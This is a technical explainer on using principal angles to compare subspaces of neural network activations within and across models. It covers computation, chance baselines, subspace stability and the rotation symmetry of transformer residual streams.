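# Comparing neural representations across models with principal angles: when a shared embedding space is a valid assumption

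## What is being compared, and why across models

Principal angles describe how two subspaces of one vector space lie relative to each other. If all of them are zero, one subspace contains the other. If all of them are 90 degrees, every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Camille Jordan worked out the idea in 1875 for geometry in any number of dimensions. Neural network researchers have since adopted it because much of what a network computes seems to lie in low-dimensional subspaces of a much larger space. The angles are straightforward to use within a single layer of one network, but using them to compare two networks is harder because each network has its own space.

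### From a network to a matrix

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns one vector of numbers into another. An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one position in its input. The number of entries in that vector, d, is the layer's width, and the layer's activation space is the space of all vectors with d entries. A layer of width 4,096 has an activation space with 4,096 dimensions, one for each unit (or neuron).

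Most of the examples below come from transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Different layers can keep their information separate by writing it to different subspaces, and a single attention head (a component that moves information from one token to another) often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions. This is a good reason to compare whole subspaces and not just single coordinates.

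A text of fifty tokens yields fifty activations at every layer, so an experimenter has to choose how to get one vector per input. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, take the residual stream at the last token. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages it over the last eight tokens. Stacking the vectors for n inputs as rows gives the activation matrix, which has n rows and d columns, where d is the model's width. Tsatsos ran 450 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, so the activation matrix at each layer is 450 by 4,096.

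*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, starts from this same matrix, which can be read by row or by column. Each row is a point in the d-dimensional activation space and represents what the model computed for one input. Each column records one unit's activations over all n inputs, so it is a vector in an n-dimensional space whose axes are the inputs. Reading by row requires the model's own coordinates, whereas reading by column requires only the list of inputs, which any other model can share.

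### Subspaces, principal components and rotation

A subspace is a flat part of a space that passes through the origin, such as a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional equivalent. An orthonormal basis specifies a subspace using vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, whose weighted sums are exactly the points in the subspace. The same subspace can have many such bases. For example, rotating two perpendicular basis vectors within their plane gives another basis for that plane. The principal angles between two subspaces are the same whichever bases are used.

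Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to get a subspace from an activation matrix. It first subtracts each column's average to centre the points on the origin. Then it finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The first k directions form an orthonormal basis for a k-dimensional activation subspace. PCA ranks directions only by spread, so a direction that strongly affects the model's behaviour can still rank low.

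Running the same four inputs through two toy models of width three shows how the comparison works and where problems start.

| Input | Activation in model A | Activation in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4, 0) | (−4, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (−3, −4, 0) | (4, −3, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

Every column already averages zero. In model A, the points spread most along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). This first component accounts for 50 of the 52 units of total squared length, or 96%. The second component, (0, 0, 1), accounts for the other 2. The two components form an orthonormal basis for a plane that contains all four points, so the points have no spread in the remaining direction.

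Model B is model A after a quarter turn about the third axis. This rotation preserves every distance and angle between points, so the two clouds of points have exactly the same shape. For example, inputs 1 and 3 are √26, or about 5.1, apart in both models. Yet B's leading component is (−0.8, 0.6, 0), and its dot product with A's leading component is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the angle between the two leading directions is 90 degrees. Someone who saw only that angle would conclude that the models had nothing in common. Reversing the quarter turn reduces the angle to zero.

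Whether A and B should count as the same is a matter of judgment, and Klabunde and colleagues give a case where they should not. Some word representations have axes with fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", and rotating the representation loses those meanings. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no such built-in axes, since rotating it along with the weights that interact with it leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

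### What people want from the comparison

Much of the demand for comparing representations across models is practical and starts with probes. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from activations. A linear probe has a weight vector w and an offset b, and it scores an activation x as w · x + b, so only movement along w changes the score. Researchers have built probes to detect true statements, deceptive responses and harmful requests. Probes need only a few hundred labelled examples and very little computation per input.

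When the model is upgraded, w still refers to the coordinates of the old model, which is no longer running. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tried to transfer probes across such upgrades, using all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. They acknowledge that the need for transfer is narrow. If the original labelled texts are still available, training a new probe on the new model takes little compute and usually works better. Transfer is useful when the texts have been deleted, privacy rules prevent moving them, or they belong to an outside vendor. Tsatsos considers an auditor who has to deal with many successors to one base model and would rather not collect labels and refit the probe for each release.

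A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. It is often computed by averaging the activations over texts that show some concept and subtracting the average over texts that do not. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering and probing tend to favour different directions. They built a continuous range of directions between a classifier-like direction, which corrects for the spread within each class, and the plain difference of averages. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to the plain difference than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Two models could therefore have matching probe directions for a concept but different steering directions, so a comparison across models should state which kind it compares.

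Of the things people try to transfer between models, feature dictionaries take the most computation to train. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which has many more entries than the activation space has dimensions. Ideally, each entry, or feature, stands for something a person can name. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary trained on a 70-million-parameter language model as the starting point for one on a 160-million-parameter model from the same family. Reaching high reconstruction quality took about 30–50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation used for the transfer. This is a proof of concept on two small, related models, and may not predict the saving for other pairs. *One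 Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a more ambitious scheme that maps several models' activations into one shared space, where the existing probes and dictionary can be applied to a newly added model.

Other researchers compare models to learn what changed between them, rather than to move a tool from one to another. For example, they may ask how much of a model's internal organisation survives fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, for instance to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Principal angles seem well suited to this question. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reports them layer by layer for translation models that were fine-tuned separately. The models activated largely the same neurons, but in the upper layers their dominant directions had moved well apart, which a count of shared neurons would have missed. The paper offers this as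 a reason why merging the models' weights harmed translation.

The most theoretical motive is to find out whether different models learn the same concepts at all. Chen and colleagues consider the strong form of this idea, that all good models arrive at the same representation of the data, unlikely to be true, but they see plenty of support for weaker forms. The subtitle of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes language and vision models as agreeing "approximately up to a rotation". Models A and B in the table are related in this way, even though the raw angle between their leading directions was the largest possible.

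### Two models, two spaces

All of these projects face the same obstacle, which is that principal angles are defined between subspaces of a single space, and each model has its own space. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, gives the example of two image classifiers with similar accuracy. One represents a fluffy Persian cat as a list of 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, and the other as a list of 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65. The angle between these vectors is undefined because a dot product requires vectors of equal length.

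Comparison is more dangerous when the widths are equal. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5-9B come from different developers, but all have width 4,096. Software will return a full list of angles between a subspace of one and a subspace of another, and the output will not show that coordinate 17 in the first model has no particular connection with coordinate 17 in the second. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) states that a direct comparison of independently trained networks is ill-defined until both are expressed in a common coordinate system.

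Maiorca also demonstrates this with real networks, which is more convincing than a toy example. The demonstration uses five separate training runs of one autoencoder, a network that compresses images (here, handwritten digits) and then reconstructs them. Fitting PCA to each run separately gives five nearly identical plots, with the same digits clustered in the same arrangement, but applying the first run's PCA to the other four gives a jumble. The data and the learning problem were the same throughout, so the runs share structure, but the first run's axes don't reveal it in the others.

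What, then, entitles anyone to report an angle between two models? There are three possible answers.

If two models come from the same pretrained weights, they may have inherited the same coordinates. Further training may have left the axes roughly where they were, so that one can compare the subspaces directly. *One Model to Translate Them All?* relies on this assumption and computes angles without mapping one model's space to the other's. The assumption can hold partly. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors trained on the instruction-tuned member of one model family and added unchanged to the base model gave 38% of the improvement the base model got from its own vectors.

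One can instead run the same anchor inputs through both models and fit a function that maps one model's activations onto the other's. Alpman and Altun do this with 600 unlabelled sentences, keeping the map as close to a rotation as the models' different widths allow. Any angle measured afterwards depends on the map as well as the models, and a map that can bend and stretch the activations enough could make two quite different models look alike.

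One can also compare models over shared inputs by describing each model by how it responds to the same n texts or images. Both descriptions then lie in one n-dimensional space, even if the models have different widths. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) does this by recording how closely each activation aligns with the activations of a fixed set of anchor texts. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) sorts existing similarity measures into two broad camps, those that fit a map between neurons and those that compare tables of similarity between inputs. Inherited coordinates fit neither camp because they arise only when two models share a history. Comparing over shared inputs assumes the least about the models, but even when it shows that two models distinguish the inputs in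 the same way, it may not provide a way to use a probe for one model on the other.

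## How principal angles are computed and read

The calculation is the same whether two models inherited the same coordinates, a map aligns their spaces, or they are compared on shared inputs. It takes a few lines of code and returns a list of angles. Interpreting them is harder because they depend on how many dimensions each subspace has and how the researcher chose those dimensions. Many of the examples below compare two subspaces within a single model, where the coordinates clearly match.

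### The definition and a calculation by hand

Principal angles appear in Jordan's *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions*. Hotelling (1936), working in statistics, derived their cosines as correlations between two sets of variables in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*. The definition and algorithm usually used today come from *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973).

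The first principal angle between two subspaces F and G, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector u in F and a unit vector v in G. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between the vectors of F at right angles to the first u and the vectors of G at right angles to the first v, so it cannot be smaller than θ₁. The process continues in the same way until one of the subspaces has no directions left. The pairs of vectors may not be unique, but the angles always are.

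Nobody runs this search step by step, because one matrix factorisation gives all the angles. Put an orthonormal basis of F in the columns of a matrix U, and one of G in the columns of V. Every unit vector in F is then Uy for some unit vector y, and every unit vector in G is Vz for some unit vector z. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals yᵀ(UᵀV)z. Finding the closest pair therefore means finding the y and z that make this expression largest. The singular value decomposition (SVD) solves exactly that problem. It rewrites a matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The stretch factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values, and they are also the successive maxima of the search. So

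cos θᵢ = σᵢ(UᵀV).

Take two planes in three dimensions. F is the floor, with basis vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). G is a tilted plane with basis vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.48, 0.36, 0.8). The matrix UᵀV holds the four dot products between these vectors:

| | First vector of G | Second vector of G |
|---|---|---|
| First vector of F | 0.6 | −0.48 |
| Second vector of F | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The two columns are at right angles, since 0.6 × (−0.48) + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0, so the singular values are the lengths of the columns, √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 and √(0.2304 + 0.1296) = 0.6. The principal angles are arccos 1 = 0° and arccos 0.6 = 53.1°.

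The step-by-step search gives the same result. The vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) lies in both planes, so the first angle is zero. The only direction left in F is (−0.8, 0.6, 0), the only one left in G is (−0.48, 0.36, 0.8), and their dot product is 0.384 + 0.216 = 0.6. No entry in the table equals 1, so comparing the basis vectors in pairs would have missed the shared line.

The 0° angle was unavoidable because two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line. The planes of toy models A and B also share a line, the third axis, and are otherwise perpendicular, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°. In general, subspaces of dimensions p and q in a d-dimensional space share at least p + q − d dimensions when that number is positive.

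### Unequal dimensions and very small angles

The number of principal angles between two subspaces is the dimension of the smaller one. For example, in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read relations out of a language model's activations, such as which object stands left of another or which variable is greater. They then compared the subspaces that the relation directions span. Their arithmetic task has one relation type and their spatial task has two, so comparing them means finding the single angle between a line and a plane. The subspaces for most of their five tasks were nearly disjoint, but these two overlapped strongly.

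When two subspaces have different dimensions and all their principal angles are zero, the larger subspace contains the smaller one, but the two are not equal. For example, any single direction inside a 1,000-dimensional subspace has a principal angle of zero with that subspace.

The bases must be orthonormal, or the singular values will depend on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them within each basis, as well as on how well the subspaces align. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Transformers learn factored representations* about regression coefficients, whose scales are arbitrary. The usual fix is a QR factorisation, which turns any set of independent vectors into an orthonormal basis for the same subspace.

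Rounding makes very small angles inaccurate. Near zero, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so a small angle barely changes the cosine. In single precision, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, whose arccosine is 0.02°. In bfloat16, a coarser format in which many language models run, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, whose arccosine is 5°, so a program that stores its cosines in bfloat16 cannot report any angle between 0° and 5°.

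Rounding can also push a singular value slightly above 1, where the arccosine is undefined. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) clamps the values to the range from 0 to 1 before converting them, which prevents the error message but doesn't restore the lost digits. Björck and Golub's method restores them by subtracting from V the part that lies in F. The singular values of the remainder, V − U(UᵀV), are the sines of the angles. Sines are accurate near 0° and poor near 90°, so SciPy's routine uses sines below 45° and cosines above. These corrections matter little for angles of 40° or 60°, but they do matter when someone compares a model with a barely altered copy of itself.

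### Reducing the list to one number

Comparing two 256-dimensional subspaces gives 256 principal angles, and most papers report one summary of them. The choice of summary can reverse a conclusion. Suppose one pair of planes in four-dimensional space has principal angles of 45° and 90°, and another pair has angles of 65° and 65°. The first pair is more similar if judged by the smallest angle but less similar if judged by the largest.

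| Summary | Pair at 45° and 90° | Pair at 65° and 65° | Closer pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 45° | 65° | 45° and 90° |
| Largest angle | 90° | 65° | 65° and 65° |
| Mean angle | 67.5° | 65° | 65° and 65° |
| Mean cosine | 0.35 | 0.42 | 65° and 65° |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.25 | 0.18 | 45° and 90° |

Even the mean cosine and the mean squared cosine disagree, because squaring gives more weight to the best-aligned directions.

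The smallest angle suits questions such as whether two concepts share any direction. The largest angle is the strict test of whether everything in one subspace has a counterpart in the other. The mean squared cosine has the clearest interpretation of the five. When a random unit vector from the smaller subspace is projected onto the larger one, the mean squared cosine is the fraction of its squared length that remains, on average. It also needs no SVD, since it is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV divided by the smaller dimension. For the hand-worked planes this gives (0.36 + 0.2304 + 0.64 + 0.1296) / 2 = 0.68, which matches (1² + 0.6²) / 2.

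Papers summarise principal angles in different ways. Shai and colleagues and Diego-Simón and colleagues report the mean squared cosine, as does *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) when comparing the subspaces for different model behaviours. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* uses the mean angle to compare weight matrices. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, average the cosines without squaring them. Readers have to check which measure a paper uses, because papers call several of them "overlap" or "alignment", and they all range from 0 to 1 once the angles are converted to cosines.

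Every summary in the table except the smallest and largest angles weights all directions equally, although the first principal component may carry most of the variance and the last almost none. *Keep It CALM* (2026), which studies unsafe concepts in text-to-image models, reports the mean angle, the mean squared cosine and captured energy, the fraction of an embedding's squared length that lies inside the subspace. Captured energy is probably more relevant to removing a concept or moving a probe, because it gives more weight to directions along which the embeddings have larger components.

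### What unrelated subspaces would score

Two random subspaces of a large space are nearly perpendicular, but they get further from perpendicular as their dimension grows. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so if the vector points in a random direction, each squared coordinate averages 1/d. A k-dimensional subspace therefore captures k/d of the vector's squared length on average, and the mean squared cosine of the principal angles between two random k-dimensional subspaces is also k/d. If the subspaces have different dimensions p and q, the mean is the larger of the two divided by d.

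The smallest angle falls well below what this average suggests, because it is the result of a search for the closest pair. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) gives the exact distribution of the squared cosines between two random subspaces. As the dimensions grow in fixed proportion, their histogram settles onto a fixed curve, the Wachter distribution, which *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) reviews. With a = p/d and b = q/d, the upper edge of the curve is

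λ₊ = (√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))²,

and for equal dimensions this simplifies to 4(k/d)(1 − k/d). The largest squared cosine between unrelated subspaces sits near this edge. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) states that the edge stays below 1 exactly when a + b is less than 1. Beyond that point the subspaces have to intersect, as the two planes in three dimensions did.

For k = 256 and d = 4,096, the mean squared cosine is 1/16, so the root-mean-square cosine is 0.25. The largest squared cosine is near 4 × (1/16) × (15/16) = 0.234. Its square root is 0.484, which corresponds to an angle of 61°. A smallest angle of 61° between two such subspaces is thus no evidence of overlap, even though a 61° angle between two individual vectors in this space would be extraordinary. The chance levels at width 4,096 change quickly with k:

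| k | Mean squared cosine | Root-mean-square cosine | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 83° |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.13 | 76° |
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 61° |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 30° |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0° |

The formula for the edge describes large subspaces. For a handful of dimensions it is safer to simulate, which takes seconds.

Even in small spaces, comparing angles with chance can change which one indicates the closer match. *Does LeWorldModel Preserve Local Action Geometry?* (Vasilev and Nayak, 2026) compared a model that predicts the effects of a robot's actions with the simulator it imitates, measuring the angle between the directions in action space that each responds to most. The median angle was 36° on a task with two action dimensions and 42° on a task with five. Two random lines differ by a median of 45° in two dimensions and about 70° in five, so the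 42° is much further from chance than the 36°.

Principal angles in large spaces cluster near 90°, which hides real differences. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) drew random low-rank subspaces in a space of about 4,000 dimensions and found a mean principal angle of 88.7°. A mean of 85° looks similar but can reflect much more overlap. If all three principal angles between two three-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space are 85°, their mean squared cosine is 0.0076, about ten times the chance level.

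A baseline also has to use the same statistic as the result. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads of dimension 128 in a model of width 768. For orthonormal bases, the chance overlap would be 128/768 = 0.167. The paper instead compares the heads' weight matrices without making their bases orthonormal, derives a chance level of 0.143, and confirms it by simulation. A reported overlap of 0.15 between two heads would be close to chance under either statistic, so it would not show that the heads are aligned.

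Greater overlap than random subspaces would show is only weak evidence of shared structure, however. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so two unrelated sets of texts will both load on them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) builds a four-dimensional subspace for changes of persona in each of four domains (medicine, code, finance and sports) and measures how far the domains agree. The mean squared cosine is 0.513, about 657 times the chance value of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. But the same analysis gives 0.801 for writing style and 0.455 for topic. These comparisons show, as the factor of 657 cannot, that persona directions carry across domains less than style directions and somewhat more than topic directions. A permutation test supports the difference between persona and topic.

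Shai and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, an untrained copy of the network. They trained small transformers on sequences that combined five hidden, independent processes, and found a subspace for each process. Before training, these subspaces already overlapped substantially at every k, whereas random planes in the same 120-dimensional space would have an expected overlap of only 2/120, or 0.017. The drop in overlap during training is therefore much better evidence than a comparison with random planes, since the untrained network has the same architecture and inputs.

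### Where the subspace comes from

A layer has no canonical k-dimensional subspace, so the researcher has to construct one, most commonly from the leading principal components. These require no labels, but a few units with very large activations can dominate the first component. If the researcher doesn't centre the data, the leading direction tends to point towards the average activation, so two sets of texts with similar average activations will seem to share a direction that doesn't distinguish between texts within either set.

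Class means give a smaller and more targeted subspace. With c classes, the means span at most c − 1 dimensions once the overall mean is subtracted. Probe weights or regression coefficients give the directions from which a linear readout can recover a property. Sadeghi and Becker found that these directions can differ from those between class means.

Feucht and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August, and searched for a subspace in which swapping activations between two prompts changes the answer as predicted. This intervention ties the subspace to the model's behaviour, which variance alone doesn't do. Around layers 16 to 20, the subspaces for the answers to different tasks overlapped far more than 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces did. The random baseline is somewhat too easy to beat, because each search started inside the leading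 principal components of its own data and not in the whole space. But this doesn't easily explain why the overlap rises in those particular layers, where the model combines the numbers.

Means and weights can define a subspace poorly when they are nearly parallel. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0) span the horizontal plane, but changing the last coordinate of the second vector from 0 to 0.01 tilts that plane by 45°. The plane's second direction depends entirely on the 0.01 difference between the vectors, so an error of that size can change that direction completely. Björck and Golub showed that errors in the angles grow with the condition number of the spanning vectors, the ratio of their largest singular value to their smallest, which is about 200 for the original pair. Two probes for closely related concepts could easily produce such a pair.

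The measured overlap also depends on the choice of k. Some researchers fix it in advance, and others take as many components as needed to reach a share of the variance, often 95%. In the experiments of Shai and colleagues, the overlap between processes fell during training only in the first two components. Each process has two dimensions of its own, so further components mostly dilute the result. A researcher who had looked only at k = 10 might have missed the separation. Nobody knows the right k for real language data, so it makes sense to report the overlap over a range of values, each with its own chance level.

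### How far a leading subspace can swing

Principal components come with a specific guarantee, the Davis–Kahan theorem. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, a d × d table of how each pair of units varies together. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them. Let Σ̂ be a second covariance matrix, for instance an estimate from a limited set of prompts. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that depends only on the eigenvalues of Σ. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives it in one line for the leading k-dimensional subspaces of the two matrices:

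sin θ_max ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

The sine of the largest principal angle is at most twice the size of the change in the covariance matrix, ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖, divided by the gap between the last eigenvalue inside the subspace and the first one outside it. The size of the change is the largest change in variance along any single direction.

Suppose the variances along three axes are 5, 1.01 and 0.99, so the leading plane contains the first and second axes. If a slightly different set of prompts gives 5, 0.99 and 1.01, no variance changes by more than 0.02, but the leading plane now contains the first and third axes, and its largest angle with the old plane is 90°. The gap at k = 2 was only 0.02, so the bound on the sine of this angle is 2 × 0.02 / 0.02 = 2, which is uninformative because no sine exceeds 1. At k = 1 the gap is 3.99 and the bound is 0.01, so the same change in the data can move the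 leading direction by no more than 0.6°.

Yu and colleagues give an example in which the factor of 2 cannot be improved. The leading eigenvalues all equal 3 and the rest equal 1, so the gap is 2. A change of just over 1, or just over half the gap, brings all of them close to 2 and reverses their order, making the new leading subspace perpendicular to the old one.

Among the eigenvalue gaps, only the one between the kth and (k+1)th affects whether the k-dimensional subspace is stable. Ties among the first k eigenvalues let the individual components rotate among themselves, which scrambles a component-by-component comparison but leaves the subspace unchanged. Without a gap at k, the largest angle is much less stable than the mean squared cosine. If an orthogonal direction from outside the subspace replaces one of 256 directions, the largest angle jumps from 0° to 90°, while the mean squared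 cosine falls only from 1 to 0.996. The largest angle is therefore a poor choice unless the researcher has chosen k at a clear drop in the eigenvalues.

Activation studies often have few samples relative to the dimension of the space. Tsatsos's 450 prompts, for example, can give at most 449 non-zero eigenvalues in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The bound describes the worst case, so a large value doesn't prove that a subspace is unstable. Recomputing the subspace from different samples tests its stability directly. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* does this by bootstrap, redrawing the data with replacement. Its subspaces agreed across redraws far better than random ones would. The agreement between two redraws of one model's data also gives a ceiling for comparisons between models, since two different models are unlikely to agree more closely than that.

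On Vasilev and Nayak's five-dimensional task, the leading planes of the model and the simulator had a median largest angle of 40° over 500 states. When they kept only the 302 states with a clear gap after the second eigenvalue in both, the median fell to 35°. A similar restriction for the single leading direction kept 449 states and lowered the median only from 41.5° to 41.1°. Part of the apparent disagreement between the planes may therefore have come from directions that the data did not clearly determine, but most of it remained.

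## Why two separately trained models do not share coordinates

Two transformers can compute the same outputs and still have leading subspaces at any angle to each other. One can prove this by rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting the weights so that no output changes. Separately trained models aren't exact rotated copies of each other, but experiments so far suggest that a rotation accounts for much of the difference between them.

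### Rotating a model without changing its outputs

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which means that QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I. Multiplying vectors by Q rotates or reflects them and preserves every length and angle. Write a residual-stream vector as a row h, so that its rotated version is hQ. Each block of a transformer (an attention layer or a feed-forward layer) normalises h, multiplies it by a reading matrix W_in, carries out some nonlinear computation, multiplies the result by a writing matrix W_out, and adds it back to h. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that the following changes leave the model's outputs the same:

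| Weights | Original | Rotated twin |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | W_E | W_E Q |
| Matrices that read from the stream | W_in | QᵀW_in |
| Matrices that write to the stream | W_out | W_out Q |
| Biases that write to the stream | b | bQ |
| Final output matrix | W_head | QᵀW_head |

The proof follows one token through both networks. Where the original looks up the starting vector h, the twin looks up hQ. Next comes the normalisation. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the divisor is the same for h and hQ, and

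RMSNorm(hQ) = RMSNorm(h)Q.

The twin's reading matrix then cancels the rotation, since RMSNorm(h)Q · QᵀW_in = RMSNorm(h)W_in. All attention patterns and neuron activations inside the block are therefore the same in both models. If the original block writes z to the stream, the twin writes zQ, so the twin's new stream vector is hQ + zQ = (h + z)Q. The same argument applies to every later block, and QᵀW_head cancels the rotation at the output.

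A real RMSNorm layer also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain after dividing, and stretching the axes by different amounts doesn't commute with rotating them. Before rotating, we can move the gains out of the normalisation layer by replacing the reading matrix W_in with diag(g)W_in, where diag(g) is the diagonal matrix of gains. This works because multiplying by the gains and then by W_in is the same as multiplying by diag(g)W_in.

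LayerNorm, the older normalisation used in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates and adds a learned offset. Subtracting the average is the same as multiplying by the matrix M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of d ones. Ashkboos and colleagues multiply the embedding and everything written to the stream by M in advance, so the coordinates of each stream vector always average zero and LayerNorm's subtraction has no effect. The next reading matrix multiplies the offset, and the result becomes part of that matrix's bias. The remaining operation is RMSNorm, so the earlier proof applies.

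Engineers rely on this symmetry. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the residual stream onto its principal components and deleted the smallest ones, removing up to 25% of Llama-2 70B's parameters while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same symmetry to make models easier to store at four bits per number. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the symmetry directly by applying random rotations to a trained model with a test loss of about 3.02. Rounding errors increased the loss slightly on average, but by far less than it usually varies between random seeds.

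### Identical functions at any angle

Take a model with four dimensions whose leading subspace is the plane spanned by the first two axes, e₁ and e₂. Choose a Q that turns the stream by an angle φ in the plane of e₁ and e₃, and by the same φ in the plane of e₂ and e₄:

- e₁ becomes cos φ e₁ + sin φ e₃
- e₂ becomes cos φ e₂ + sin φ e₄
- e₃ becomes −sin φ e₁ + cos φ e₃
- e₄ becomes −sin φ e₂ + cos φ e₄

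The first two of these vectors span the twin's leading plane. Their dot products with e₁ and e₂ form the matrix UᵀV, which has cos φ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both singular values are cos φ, so both principal angles equal φ, which can be anything from 0° to 90°. The two models give the same output for every input, whatever φ is.

In a wide model, a uniformly random Q turns any subspace into a random one, so the angles between a model and its twin are at the chance levels given earlier, such as a smallest angle of about 61° for 256-dimensional subspaces at width 4,096. A raw comparison at chance level therefore can't distinguish an exact copy from an unrelated model. Raw similarity well above chance is more informative, because it would be unlikely if the two models' coordinates had nothing in common.

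This seems to contradict a standard fact about principal angles. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, for example, describes subspace analyses as "orthogonal-invariant by construction". They are, provided the same rotation applies to both subspaces. Activations are rows here and basis vectors are columns, so rotating the stream by Q turns a basis U into QᵀU. If both bases turn together, the matrix that determines the angles is

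(QᵀU)ᵀ(QᵀV) = UᵀQQᵀV = UᵀV,

and nothing has changed. If the first model turns by P and the second by Q, the matrix is

(PᵀU)ᵀ(QᵀV) = UᵀPQᵀV,

and a suitable PQᵀ can produce any set of angles that two subspaces of those dimensions can have. Two concept subspaces inside one model always turn together, so the angle between them is a property of the model. Between two models, nothing ties P to Q. Dot products between inputs do survive separate rotations, because (hQ)(h′Q)ᵀ = hh′ᵀ, and for this reason comparisons over shared inputs avoid the problem.

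Sweeney also proves that the correct map between two models' coordinates can't be determined from their behaviour alone. Suppose a procedure computes this map using only the functions that the two models compute. Rotating the second model's coordinates leaves its function unchanged, so the procedure must return the same map as before, even though the correct map has changed. Any valid procedure must therefore use the models' activations or weights.

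### Gains restrict the exact symmetry

Moving the gains into the neighbouring weights changes how the model stores its computation. Sweeney asks which rotations are still exact symmetries if the gains stay where they are. A small case shows why most of them drop out. Suppose there are two coordinates with gains 1 and 2, and Q rotates by 45°. In the rotated coordinates, the stretch diag(1, 2) becomes

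Qᵀ diag(1, 2) Q = [1.5, −0.5; −0.5, 1.5],

with the semicolon separating the rows. The −0.5 entries mix the two coordinates, and a list of gains has nowhere to store them.

Sweeney's theorem covers the general case. If no two coordinates have the same gain in every normalisation layer, the only orthogonal symmetries left in an RMSNorm model are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of any number of them. LayerNorm allows only permutations, with or without a flip of all the signs, because flipping only some signs would change the size of the average it subtracts. In four dimensions, this leaves 384 symmetries for RMSNorm and 48 for LayerNorm, instead of a continuous range of rotations.

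The condition on the gains seems to hold in practice. Sweeney checked five public models and found that up to 345 coordinates in a single layer shared their gain with another coordinate, but no two coordinates had the same gains in every layer. Random signed permutations changed the output scores of five RMSNorm models by at most 0.00013, while flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its output scores by as much as 106.

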